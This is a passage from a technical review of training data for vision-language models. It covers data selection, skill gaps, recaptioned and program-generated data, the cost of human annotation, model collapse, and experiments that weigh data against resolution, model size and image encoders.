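The ratings may have been too coarse. Over 97% of turns scored 4 or 5 for formatting, and over 85% did for relevance, so these scales barely distinguished between turns. Setting a minimum score for dependence on the image removes many questions about charts and mathematics, which are useful even when part of the answer comes from general knowledge. The team concluded only that these ratings are poor filters, and pointed to other methods that had worked.

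Selecting data by a plausible measure of quality can work worse than selecting it at random. In the ScalSelect comparison, the longest examples gave 83.1% of the full-data score and those with mid-range perplexity gave 81.8%, while a random selection gave 95.7%. When Sun and colleagues reversed their rule and kept the highest-scoring examples, which look like the clearest questions, a tenth of Vision-Flan gave 89.1%, also below random selection.

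Human ratings were a better but imperfect guide. Dong and colleagues divided their data into three stages of increasing difficulty, had people rate samples from each stage, and trained the same pretrained model on 2 million examples from each.

| Stage | Examples in the stage | Difficulty | Complexity | Relevance of text to image | Score from 2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 21 million | 1.90 | 2.44 | 3.94 | 57.8 |
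| Instruction | 12 million | 2.15 | 2.62 | 4.45 | 61.9 |
| Preference | 3.5 million | 2.20 | 2.74 | 4.55 | 61.3 |

Higher-rated data is scarcer, consistent with the shortage claim, and replacing knowledge data with instruction data added 4.1 points. At 1.7 points per doubling, a developer would need about five times as many examples to get the same gain without better data. But the preference data, which had the highest ratings and the smallest supply, led to a slightly lower score than the instruction data. The team thinks it was too complex for a model that hadn't yet learned the basics.

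Training on the stages in order of difficulty beat training on all 36.5 million examples mixed together. Dong and colleagues describe this as a change from a logarithmic curve to a nearly straight one. But both runs used the same examples, so the gain came from the order of training and doesn't show that any kind of data was in short supply.

ByteDance built the instruction collection by trial and error. The team tested a mixture by training a model on 2 million examples from it. They halved one type of data at a time and kept the cut if the benchmark score rose, and they added new datasets that did not lower the score. This method defines quality by its effect on the benchmarks, which is probably why it worked better than general ratings, but it also ties the collection to those benchmarks.

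### Which skills lack examples

A collection can have too many examples in total and still too few of some kinds. The clearest evidence comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. In *Data Metabolism*, they gathered 38 million examples from more than 200 open sources, then removed duplicates, mismatched images and poor answers. This left about 12 million examples, including some rewritten answers they had added. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 million examples and tested several additions separately. The table groups their 18 tests into three kinds.

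| Training data | Real-world questions | Reasoning | Text-rich images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial 2.5 million examples | 51.0 | 45.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| With more varied tasks | 57.8 | 47.3 | 72.6 | 59.2 |
| With text-rich images | 56.8 | 48.5 | 81.3 | 60.7 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 62.5 | 56.7 | 67.4 | 62.2 |
| With conversational answers | 59.2 | 50.3 | 69.3 | 59.6 |
| All of the data | 65.7 | 58.5 | 83.3 | 69.1 |
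| All of the data, without the answer-quality filter | 63.2 | 57.1 | 82.9 | 67.7 |

Adding documents, tables and charts raised the score on text-rich images by 15 points but the reasoning score by only 3. Adding reasoning data raised the reasoning score by 11 points and helped just as much with real-world questions, but hardly affected text-rich images. Filtering out poor answers added 1.4 points to the average. For this model, missing kinds of examples were a much bigger problem than bad examples. The additions differed in size, so the table doesn't show which kind of example is most useful.

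The team also found that good examples can make older ones unnecessary. After adding harder questions about charts, they sharply reduced the weight of PlotQA and FigureQA, two large sets of simple chart questions. PlotQA supplies 20 million of FineVision's 89 million question–answer turns, almost 130 for each of its 157,000 charts.

Much of the rest of FineVision is similarly lopsided. According to Wiedmann and colleagues' counts for each source, about 8.4 million of its 24.3 million examples contain only text. One set, which they converted from an object-detection dataset, supplies 23% of all answer tokens. VQA-RAD, its set of questions about radiology images, has 313 images and fewer than 1,800 questions. The other 24 million examples are of very little help to a developer who wants a model to read scans.

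Models seem unable to learn to operate a computer without examples. ScreenSpot-V2 tests whether a model can find the place on a screenshot that an instruction refers to. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on FineVision, which includes 459,000 screen examples, scored 20%. SmolVLM2, which has the same design but was trained on other data, scored zero at both 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. When Wiedmann and colleagues trained all three models for one more epoch on the screen examples, the small SmolVLM2 reached 24%, the large one 41% and the FineVision model 48%. Training data that covered the skill well therefore improved the score more than quadrupling the number of parameters did.

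Most studies average counting and spatial reasoning scores with scores for other skills, so there is little evidence about these two skills beyond the amount of training data for them. TallyQA, FineVision's main set of counting questions about photographs, has 184,000 turns, or 0.2% of FineVision's total. SpatialSense, a set of questions about how objects are placed relative to each other, has 17,000. The true totals for both skills are higher because similar questions are generated from object labels and computer-drawn scenes, but a shortage is at least plausible.

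Chinese is the only language besides English that the selection studies test. When Wu, Xia and colleagues cut Cambrian-7M to a random fifth, scores fell by 5.8 points on the English version of MMBench and by 9.3 on the Chinese version. A random cut leaves fewer examples of every skill, and skills that had few examples to begin with should suffer most. Performance probably drops further in rarer languages. FineVision leaves video and richer multilingual coverage to future work.

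The votes in ICONS also suggest that different tests benefit from different data. If the same 20% of examples had been chosen for all ten tests, 80% would have received no votes. If the choices had been unrelated, about 11% would have received none (0.8 to the tenth power). The actual share was 28%, much closer to unrelated choices, and no example got more than seven votes. Examples that teach one skill are thus often useless for another. This is how a random 80% of the data can be nearly redundant on average while the model still lacks data for some tests.

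Fine-tuning data may not be able to fill some gaps in a model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that their model didn't recognise minor landmarks and lesser-known celebrities. Adding a lot of new knowledge during fine-tuning harmed its general abilities, so they kept only well-known people, places and products in the data, which the image encoder had probably already learned. More knowledge of rare things would have to come from pretraining.

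### Open researchers and companies

The number of examples no longer explains much of the gap Wiedmann and colleagues see between open researchers and companies, at least for small models. FineVision has 24 million examples, while ByteDance used 36.5 million for SAIL-VL and Kuaishou used 12 million. Both companies relied heavily on public sources.

The companies' advantage lay in processing the data. Kuaishou paid for GPT-4o to grade free-form answers, and both companies trained many models to see which datasets helped. A university group can download the same sources but may not be able to afford this processing. Publishing the finished collections would close this part of the gap, and the selection studies help too. For instance, Wu, Xia and colleagues released their chosen subsets so that others need not repeat the compute-heavy gradient calculations.

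Kuaishou's 7-billion-parameter model, which relied on processed public data, outscored GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, by 70.7 to 63.8 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and by 876 to 736 on OCRBench. It trailed GPT-4o by 54.4 to 69.1 on MMMU, a college-level exam across many subjects, and by 54.8 to 80.6 on WildVision, in which a model judges open-ended conversations by human preferences. GPT-4o was presumably much larger, so data alone can't explain the differences. Still, Kuaishou's model did best where public datasets are plentiful, and worst on broad knowledge and on conversations like those a company can observe among its own users.

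## Experiments with model-generated training data

The fine-tuning experiments suggested that models lacked particular kinds of examples, such as questions about documents or computer screens, more than examples in general. Developers can try to generate these. A captioning model can describe web images, a program can draw charts or scenes from data it already has, and a strong model can write answers for a weaker one to copy. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers when a program can check the result. Each method still depends on real images, a capable teacher model or a reliable check.

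### Rewriting the captions of web images

Alt text is often too short, ungrammatical or irrelevant to teach a model much. In recaptioning, a developer replaces it with descriptions written by an existing vision-language model, then trains a new model on the resulting image-text pairs. Recap-DataComp-1B was made this way from DataComp's recommended selection of web images, using a LLaVA model built on Llama 3. For a second version, the captioner also received the original alt text, so that a name or date could carry over into the new caption.

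Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenVision 2*, trained the same image encoder separately on alt text and on each of the two sets of model-written captions. They then attached each encoder to a language model using the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. OCRBench scores are out of 1,000, and the other scores are percentages.

| Test | Alt text | Model captions | Model captions, with alt text as a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
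| SEED-Bench (general questions) | 58.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| GQA (scenes) | 55.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 51.8 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 238 | 291 | 303 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 82.2 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 12.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 75.3 | 74.5 | 74.7 |

Recaptioning added 4 to 9 points on questions about ordinary photographs but almost nothing on charts. Chart reading seems to depend on later training. OpenVision 2's encoder scored 13.7 on ChartQA with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe and 60.4 with the newer Open-LLaVA-Next recipe, which uses different fine-tuning data and higher resolution. Recaptioning slightly lowered the ScienceQA score. Liu and colleagues think the alt text supplies knowledge that helps on such questions, but the two sets of model captions differ by only 0.2 points, which is too little to show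 this.

The experiment compares captions for the same images, but compute differs slightly because model-written captions are longer and give the network more words to predict. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) matched total compute across all training stages and tested whether an image encoder needs separate pretraining. They pretrained encoders on web images, using alt text wherever the method needed text, then trained each one together with a language model on captions rewritten by Qwen2.5-VL-32B. An encoder that skipped pretraining did about as well on image questions. Separate pretraining on alt text may therefore add little once a model trains on rewritten captions, though this comparison doesn't measure the gain from the rewriting itself.

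*Let ViT Speak* suggests that good captions may also reduce the amount of training an encoder needs. Its encoders trained for eight epochs on a billion recaptioned images, or 8 billion image presentations. They matched or beat strong baselines, including SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder that trained on 40 billion presentations. The encoders also learned by predicting the caption's words instead of matching images to captions, so the result can't be attributed to the captions alone.

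One reason for the gains is that model-written captions mention more things. *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) found about 20 times as many names of test categories in each model-written caption as in the raw text. The results also depend on which model writes the captions. *MetaCaptioner* (2025) compared several sets of model-written captions as extra pretraining data, and its own, more detailed set gave the best scores on tests such as InfoVQA and MMMU.

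Very detailed captions can also hurt training, because they make CLIP-style matching of images and captions too easy. *TIPSv2* (2026) reports that long captions from Google's Gemini Flash did worse on their own than their quality would suggest, and that switching at random between long and simple captions worked better.

Several captions per image can make a small dataset more useful for training. *i1* (2026), which describes an open image-generating model, reports that five captions per image worked better than one, and that the advantage was larger when images were scarce. Repeated images lose most of their value after two passes, and a new caption on each pass makes the repeats less redundant. The captioner has to see the same crop as the model, or it will describe objects that the crop removed. A model that interprets images but doesn't generate them might benefit less.

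Recaptioning weakens the claim that too few image–text pairs exist, but a caption contains only what the captioner recognises. If the captioner can't identify a minor landmark, it describes the photograph as, for example, a stone tower on a hill, and the new model learns nothing about the landmark.

### Pictures with known answers

A program can generate a table of numbers, draw a chart from them, and derive questions and answers from the same numbers. The answers are correct by construction because nobody has to read them off the picture. CLEVR, an early example of program-generated data, has 70,000 computer-drawn scenes of simple objects and 700,000 questions about them. WebSight pairs 2 million screenshots of web pages with the code that produced them, to teach a model to rebuild a page from its image. A code-writing model wrote the pages.

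Documents allow a mixture of the two approaches, with real pictures and generated questions. Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues (2024), in *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, describe how they made Docmatix at Hugging Face:

1. They took PDF files for which a text transcription already existed.
2. They gave the text to Phi-3-small, a language model, and used five different prompts to get varied questions and answers.
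3. They discarded the 15% of pairs that contained code or an answer marked "unanswerable".
4. They matched the remaining pairs with images of the pages.

The resulting dataset had 9.5 million questions about 2.4 million page images, making it 240 times the size of DocVQA, the main open dataset until then. The language model did not need the page images as input, so its weakness at reading images did not affect the data.

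To test the data, the team trained Florence-2, a model with 700 million parameters, on a subset with 4% of the questions and then for one epoch on DocVQA. The subset had about 380,000 questions, compared with DocVQA's 39,000. Florence-2 scored 71.4 on DocVQA's test, up from 60.1 when it was trained for several epochs on DocVQA alone. A model with 8 billion parameters and general training scored 74.0, so a small amount of suitable data nearly made up for Florence-2 being more than ten times smaller. Open data for this skill had been too scarce, and a small language model generated the missing questions.

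Generated examples may also have helped DatologyAI's models to locate objects, though that experiment changed the rest of the data too.

### Answers from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer shows images and questions to a strong model, filters its answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model on the ones that remain. Meteor's training data, for example, started with hard questions from academic datasets that had answers but no explanations. Claude 3 Haiku wrote the reasoning and GPT-4V removed poor examples, leaving 1.1 million.

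Model-written text is now so common that untreated baseline datasets often contain it. *20/20 Vision Language Models* notes that the creators of MAmmoTH-VL had used open models to rewrite its annotations as longer, step-by-step answers. DatologyAI therefore compared two datasets that both contained model-written text.

The teacher model's ability limits what a student model can learn from its outputs. Laurençon and colleagues warned in 2024 that even the best models often got visual mathematics wrong, so their answers made poor training data. One workaround is to have a language model write variations on a small set of correct problems, as in Geo170K, which has 177,000 geometry questions based on only 9,000 images. The best teachers are much stronger now, and distillation can help weaker models catch up with them, but the developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy and can't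 get new data through distillation alone.

### Molmo2 and the cost of human data

Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, report in *Molmo2* that the strongest open video models were trained either on outputs of proprietary models or on undisclosed data. The team tried to avoid training on such outputs by building nine datasets of its own.

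| Data | Who made it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Long video captions | People | 104,000 videos and 431,000 clips |
| Questions and answers about videos | People, with model drafts | 140,000 pairs |
| Pointing at things in videos | People | 650,000 queries, about 6 points each |
| Tracking objects through videos | People | 15,000 queries on 3,600 clips |
| Questions about sets of images | People, with model drafts | 72,000 pairs |
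| Questions from video captions and speech | Models | 1.3 million pairs |
| Pointing across several images | Models, from human labels | 470,000 examples |
| Questions about sets of charts and documents | Models and programs | 188,000 examples |

(The 1.3 million pairs count as two datasets.)

Annotators captioned each clip by describing it aloud, which lets people include more detail than typing does. Software transcribed the speech, a language model tidied the transcript, and an earlier Molmo model added details from single frames. The captions average 924 words per video, compared with 547 in LLaVA-Video-178K, a large collection of model-written captions.

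Some of the wording in the data came from a proprietary model. For the questions about videos, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted answers from text captions produced by the team's own captioner, and annotators accepted or corrected the drafts. No proprietary model processed the videos themselves.

The new data helped most with skills that older datasets hardly covered. When Clark and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on video data alone, adding their captions and questions to academic datasets raised its average on question benchmarks from 62.9 to 64.8 and its score for detailed captions from 5.0 to 39.5. The full 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.1 on 15 video tests, two of them the team's own, compared with 59.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B. But it trailed Qwen3-VL-8B by 18 points on MathVista and 17 on MMMU, possibly because the team had little training data for reasoning about images.

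By a rough estimate, collecting this data took people about 21,500 hours, or eleven years of full-time work for one person. The pointing data contains about 3.9 million points, which would take about 10,800 hours at ten seconds each, including finding the right frame. Reading out the video captions at 150 words a minute would take another 10,700 hours. That figure overstates the speaking time, since a model added some of the words, but it leaves out the time spent watching. The final training run of the 8-billion-parameter model took about 12,200 hours on H100 chips, and an hour of a person's time usually costs much more than an hour on a rented H100. Human data of this quality therefore probably costs a small laboratory more than the final training run, but it is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on compute.

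Models trained on human data can also generate more training data. The team trained a captioner on its human captions, ran it on 300,000 other videos, and had a language model turn the new captions into question–answer pairs. This produced more than nine times as many pairs as the annotators had produced for videos.

### Tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to grade attempts instead of a supply of example answers. Epoch AI is optimistic about generated data because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, a program can run code against tests or check a calculation. AlphaZero became stronger than any human at board games by training only on games against itself, and AlphaGeometry, trained only on generated problems, solved geometry problems at olympiad level.

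Rendered images are a natural source of visual tasks with checkable answers. A program that draws a chart can grade a model's reading of its numbers, and a program that places objects in a scene can grade a model's count of them. When the task is to reproduce a screenshot in code, a program can render the model's code and compare the result with the original.

Real photographs and videos need more preparation. In Clark and colleagues' video pointing test, a point is correct if it falls inside the object's outline. A vision model drew the outlines, but people had to discard the wrong ones, which left 181 examples. Once the outlines exist, a program can grade each step as well as the final answer. Clark and colleagues found that having the model point at every object before stating the total raised the share of exact counts on their test from 28.1% to 34.5%. On a test built from an existing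 tracking dataset, it made almost no difference (61.5% compared with 61.3%). They used ordinary training on examples, but the same intermediate points could serve as rewards.

### What generation costs in compute

If generated data can be as good as natural data, the limit on scaling becomes the compute needed to generate it. Epoch AI estimated how much compute this would take for a developer who already has a model with N parameters and wants to train a new one with ten times as much compute.

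A model's raw output is presumably too weak to teach a better model. Epoch AI relied on earlier work suggesting that a model can match one trained with ten times the compute if it reasons step by step, which uses about ten times as much compute per answer. Producing a token normally takes about 2N operations, so each useful token costs 20N. The new model has √10 times as many parameters, because the best model size grows with the square root of compute, and training takes six operations per parameter per token. The ratio is

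generation / training = (10 · 2N) / (6 · √10 · N) = √10/3 ≈ 1.05

Generating the data thus costs about as much as training on it, and the total compute doubles.

If the new model uses g times the compute of the old one, rather than 10 times, the ratio of generation compute to training compute is √g/3. Generation would take two thirds as much compute as training for a fourfold jump, and 3.3 times as much for a hundredfold jump, if the method worked at all at that scale. Epoch AI expects extra reasoning to stop improving answers after one or two orders of magnitude. A filter that keeps one answer in ten multiplies the compute per kept answer by ten, while training several models on the same generated data reduces the generation compute per model.

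Under the text scaling law, a developer who uses half of a fixed compute budget to generate training data gets a loss about 1% higher than one with unlimited natural data. A developer who trains on only a quarter of the ideal number of tokens gets a loss about 4.4% higher. Generating the missing data is therefore better than accepting a severe shortage, and it would be slightly better even for a developer who has half the ideal number.

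This calculation assumes that a model learns as much from generated tokens as from natural ones. Epoch AI called it very speculative in 2024 because it had seen no developer successfully use the technique to pretrain a frontier model, and it left generated data out of its forecast. There is a precedent for using compute to generate training data. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network.

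### Copied errors, narrow variety and model collapse

Models trained on generated data can inherit the generator's mistakes, which is why Vision-Flan used human-labelled tasks instead. Simple filters catch only some of these mistakes. For example, Docmatix's rules remove code and unanswerable questions but not wrong answers, so an unknown share of its question-answer pairs is wrong. Training on Docmatix still helped, which suggests that a model can tolerate some errors when the alternative is very little data.

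Clark and colleagues measured the trade-off for captions. A model trained only on the annotators' transcripts covered 13.3% of the facts in the reference captions, and the references supported 66.7% of its statements. When the training captions also included frame-by-frame details from an older model, coverage rose to 25.4% and support fell to 59.5%. Some of the unsupported statements may be true details that the annotators left out, but others are probably the older model's mistakes.

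Generated text also tends to be repetitive. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) used captions from an in-house model trained on Facebook and Instagram videos. Compared with users' own captions, the generated captions made the new model better at finding videos from a description but worse at classifying them. The paper gives repetitive phrasing, which affected about 3% of the generated captions, as a suspected cause. A small language model removed the repetition by rewriting the captions.

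Variety is harder to achieve in data that a program derives from a fixed source. Clark and colleagues converted existing object-tracking annotations into 49,000 pointing and counting questions. On a test also built from tracking annotations, a model trained on these questions scored 61.6%, slightly better than the 60.0% of a model trained on the human pointing data. On the team's more varied counting test, it scored 9.0% and the model trained on human data scored 34.3%. The human set was 13 times larger, which explains some of the gap, but the near tie on the tracking test suggests that the converted data taught a narrow version of the skill. Varied prompts and several captions per image add some variety, but they can't add subjects missing from the source.

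Model collapse can happen when models train on the outputs of earlier models for several generations. Each generation produces too few rare cases, the next learns them less well, and eventually they disappear. Epoch AI lists model collapse as the first obstacle to using generated data. It sees promising signs that checking and correcting outputs would prevent collapse, but says this is unclear.

Vision-language data has some protection because recaptioning replaces only the text, so each new captioner still works from the real image. Liu and colleagues trained encoders on as many as 12.8 billion pairs with only model-written captions, and these encoders matched or beat those trained on web text in most tests. That experiment covers only one generation of captioning. Testing the protection properly would mean training a captioner on another captioner's output several times over and tracking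 how well each one recognises rare things. The protection disappears when the images are generated too, as in Synth², where a language model writes captions and an image generator makes pictures from them.

Open-ended questions about photographs remain the hardest case, because no program can tell whether an answer to "What is unusual here?" is good. Epoch AI argues that models can judge such answers, since judging a story is easier than writing one and language models judge about as well as people do. The evidence for images is less encouraging. Wiedmann and colleagues had models rate every answer in FineVision, and training on the highly rated ones generally didn't help. Clark and colleagues got a usable score for captions by having GPT-4.1 split them into single statements, but the score depends on comparing these statements with up to five human captions of the same video. When a check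 is unreliable, Epoch AI expects quality to level off however much compute goes into generating candidates. Developers therefore still need people to write open-ended answers or correct a model's drafts.

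## Experiments that compare data with compute and architecture

A model that miscounts the people in a photograph may have trained on too few counting examples, but other faults would produce the same mistake. The developer may have used too little compute on images, leaving the model too small or too briefly trained. The image encoder may discard details needed for counting, or the language model may receive too few image tokens. The training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, may also do little to reward the use of fine visual detail. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the data fixed and changing one of the other factors.

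*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines cases where the image conflicts with what the language side of the model expects, and concludes that models encode the visual information correctly but go wrong later. If so, sharper images and better encoders would not help in these cases, but training examples in which the picture contradicts expectations might.

### Larger models and sharper images

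The cleanest way to hold the data fixed is to take finished models and change only the size of the picture. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, did this with 26 released models from the QwenVL and InternVL families, whose language models have 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used four multiple-choice benchmarks of high-resolution images, resized from 224 pixels to 8K, and fitted the share of wrong answers with a formula like the scaling law for training:

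error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the size of the language model, R is the number of image tokens it receives, and e is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. Comparisons between model sizes are more confounded than comparisons between image sizes, because larger models in a series often have a different image encoder and may have trained on different data.

The effect of resolution depended on the model's design. QwenVL models resize the whole picture, so going from 224 to 2,048 pixels gave the language model 34 to 88 times as many tokens. The median β was 0.17, so doubling the tokens removes about 11% of the error that comes from having too few, while doubling the language model removes about 34% of the error that comes from its size. InternVL models cut the picture into at most 12 tiles and choose the number mainly by the picture's shape. For 70% of questions, the same increase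 in pixels didn't change the number of tiles, so the language model received no extra tokens, and better training data can't make up for the detail it didn't receive.

Zhao and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute for answering questions between image tokens and language model size. For QwenVL, with the median exponents, the best use of twice the compute per question is 1.9 times as many image tokens and a language model 1.2 times as large. Error from too few tokens shrinks slowly as tokens are added, so more of it is left to remove. For InternVL, the rule favours larger language models.

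A single image token can also hold only a limited amount of information. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) tested models on pictures of increasingly dense text. Recognition was stable at first, then became unreliable when letters fell awkwardly across patch boundaries, and finally collapsed when the tokens ran out of capacity. Unlike the errors from misaligned patches, the information loss in the collapse was irreversible. *RVLM* (2026) uses tokens that each cover a region of the picture instead of a square patch. It compares two models with the same architecture, data and recipe, and reports that the one with region tokens needs fewer tokens and scales better with resolution.

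### Errors that remain

Zhao and colleagues sorted the results for each question in each model series into three groups. In 20% of cases, the models in the series were right more than 90% of the time across all model and image sizes. In 49%, they were right between 20% and 90% of the time, and in 31%, less than 20% of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe the last group as questions that the models get wrong at every scale tested.

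The 20% threshold doesn't quite support that description. A QwenVL series has four model sizes and each benchmark has about six image sizes, which makes about 24 combinations. If only the largest model answered a question correctly, and only at the four highest resolutions, the question would be answered correctly in 17% of combinations and be counted as one that more compute never solves. But few questions seem to be like this. The average probability of the correct option rose by only 0.014 in the group below the threshold between the quarter of settings with the least compute and the quarter with the most, compared with 0.239 in the middle group.

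How far errors can shrink depends more on the skill a question needs than on the type of scene. The team fitted the formula separately to 33 combinations of the two. For most combinations that involved reading text or identifying objects, the fitted floor was close to zero, so a larger model and more tokens should remove nearly all the errors. For reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite pictures, the floor was 78%. Skill explained 37% of the variation in the floors, and type of scene explained 8%.

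Zhao and colleagues don't trace the remaining errors to training data, and testing finished models can't show whether the data caused them. The high floor for satellite scenes could come from too few aerial examples, an encoder trained mostly on ordinary photographs, or wrong answers in the benchmark's key. To test the data explanation, someone would have to retrain one of the models with more aerial examples and measure the floor again.

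### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Some errors seem to become more common as models grow. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2) on 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. The researchers split the benchmarks into narrow tasks and compared every pair of models within a family. They recorded a case of inverse scaling when a task had at least 20 questions and the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one.

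They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The rate was highest, at 14%, on BLINK, where many questions involve several images. On BLINK's jigsaw task, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 84% and the 32-billion-parameter one 62%. Molmo 2's 4-billion-parameter model beat its 8-billion-parameter one by 79% to 59%. In all four model families, smaller models also beat larger ones at reasoning about several views of a scene. Alibaba's own report on Qwen3-VL shows a similar decline in counting, with CountBench scores falling from 88.4 to 84.9 to 80.5 as the model grows from 2 to 4 to 8 billion parameters.

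Many of the 375 cases are probably due to chance. Only 133 passed a one-sided test at the 5% level, and chance could produce up to about 520 such results in 10,434 comparisons if every pair of models were equally good. It would produce fewer here, because the larger model was better in three quarters of the comparisons. The jigsaw results are much too large to be due to chance, and 13 tasks showed the pattern in at least three families.

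Errors rarely increase steadily with model size. In 87% of the combinations of model family and task with at least one case, accuracy went up and down as models grew instead of falling throughout. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one was ahead by five or more questions in just 9 of 666 comparisons. Asking the models to reason step by step left 96 of the 375 cases in place and reversed 101. Human reviewers checked a sample of the questions and judged that 84% were real mistakes by the larger model and that the rest had wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

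Saxena and colleagues suggest four possible causes of the drops without testing them. Larger models may lose particular perceptual skills, be misled by plausible wrong options, or train on more data with a worse balance for some tasks, and the mixture-of-experts design may cause some regressions. A shortage of examples would make scores level off, but it wouldn't easily explain why a larger model scores 22 points lower. If data is responsible for the drops, its balance is a more likely cause than its amount.

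### What a separate image encoder is worth

If image encoders discarded too much detail, models that read the pixels directly should do better. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch, some with an image encoder and some with only a simple layer that feeds patches of the image to the language model. At equal compute, the two designs reached about the same loss, and as compute grew, their losses fell at the same rate. After fine-tuning, 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 47.6% on five sets of image questions without an encoder and 46.8% with one.

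These encoders started with random weights, but most developers use pretrained ones. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared models that had a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder with models that had no encoder. Both kinds used the same mixture-of-experts language models in 11 sizes and the same mixture of data, half of it text. They predicted plain text equally well, but on text that accompanies images, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 10^21 FLOP, the largest budget in the fit.

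That gap narrowed as compute grew, with each doubling removing about 23% of the reducible loss without an encoder and 19% with one. Chen and colleagues project that the two designs will perform equally well at about 6×10^21 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 4×10^21 to 10^22. This is six times beyond their fitted range but more than a thousand times below their estimate of 10^25 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, a recent large model. They expect the designs to match first on science and mathematics questions, then on charts, and much later on captions, documents and computer screens.

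The gap is larger in benchmark scores than in loss. Chen and colleagues took models trained on about 100 billion tokens and tested them on 11 benchmarks without fine-tuning.

| Active parameters | With pretrained encoder | Without encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 billion | 43.5 | 35.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.58 billion | 51.9 | 40.5 | 11.4 |
| 0.92 billion | 55.2 | 44.1 | 11.1 |
| 1.0 billion | 53.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
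| 1.6 billion | 57.7 | 48.7 | 9.0 |
| 2.2 billion | 57.7 | 51.2 | 6.5 |

At this amount of training, the largest model without an encoder scored about as well as a model that had an encoder and a language model about a quarter of the size.

Removing the encoder also changes how much data a developer needs. In Chen and colleagues' fits, ten times the compute calls for 3.4 times as many tokens with the encoder and 2.7 times as many without it, because a language model that has to learn to process images needs more parameters. Shukor and colleagues found a factor of about three for both designs, probably because their encoders also had to learn to process images.

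### The encoder as stored training data

To test what the pretrained encoder contributes, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured a model's loss on text with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. On shuffled images, models with and without the encoder did about equally well on five of six types of image. The encoder helped models use the arrangement of the patches, above all to read text.

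On documents, replacing the grey image with the real one lowered the loss by 47% when the model had an encoder, but by only 6% to 8% when it had none. When the answer contained digits that had to come from the page, seeing the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder and by two or three points without it. When the model was trained without an encoder, nearly all of the fall in loss on documents came from better language prediction. Scaling laws fitted to this loss may therefore measure progress in language more than progress in vision.

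Ge and colleagues tried three cheaper substitutes on a model with 158 million parameters:

- They nearly doubled the amount of document text per training token.
- They used patches half as wide, which gave each image four times as many tokens.
- They added an encoder with the same architecture as SigLIP 2 but random weights.

None of these helped the model read documents. Together with Shukor and colleagues' results, the failure of the untrained encoder suggests that the benefit comes from the encoder's earlier training, not its design, though this run lasted only 8 billion tokens. The first test showed the model the same documents more often, so new documents might still help. Smaller patches gave the model more detail but left room for only about a third as many images in the same number of tokens, so it saw less variety.

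A pretrained encoder adds the benefit of the data it was trained on before the language model began training on images. At 196 tokens per image, SigLIP 2's 40 billion image presentations come to about 8 trillion tokens, nearly 80 times as many as in Chen and colleagues' runs. A comparison that counts only the tokens from this later training makes the benefit of the encoder's earlier data look like a gain from architecture.

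Ge and colleagues estimated how much training could replace the encoder. If their models without an encoder kept improving at the same rate, they would match the one with an encoder on charts after about 130 billion tokens and on documents after more than 900 billion. That is roughly 3 to 23 times the 40 billion tokens they trained for. The estimate may be too high because it extrapolates a slow early trend, and Chen and colleagues saw the loss of their larger models drop sharply after a slow start. Large public models without encoders, such as Google's Gemma 4 12B, already get nearly as much from the arrangement of an image as recent models with encoders do. Some of them started from a pretrained language model and trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, compared with 20 million examples in Ge and colleagues' experiment.

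Starting from a pretrained language model saves much less image training than the amount of text it was trained on might suggest. Shukor and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with models that started from a language model trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens. On captions, the models trained from scratch caught up after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed image and text data. This fits Liew and colleagues' exchange rate of 0.013, at which 2 trillion text tokens are worth 26 billion caption tokens.

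### Changing the training objective

GenLIP, the encoder in *Let ViT Speak*, matched or beat SigLIP 2 after a fifth as many image presentations, which is the strongest evidence that a better method can replace data. An encoder can often match a picture to its caption from the general subject alone, but it needs the details to predict the caption word by word, as GenLIP does. GenLIP also had better captions than SigLIP 2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of word-by-word prediction.

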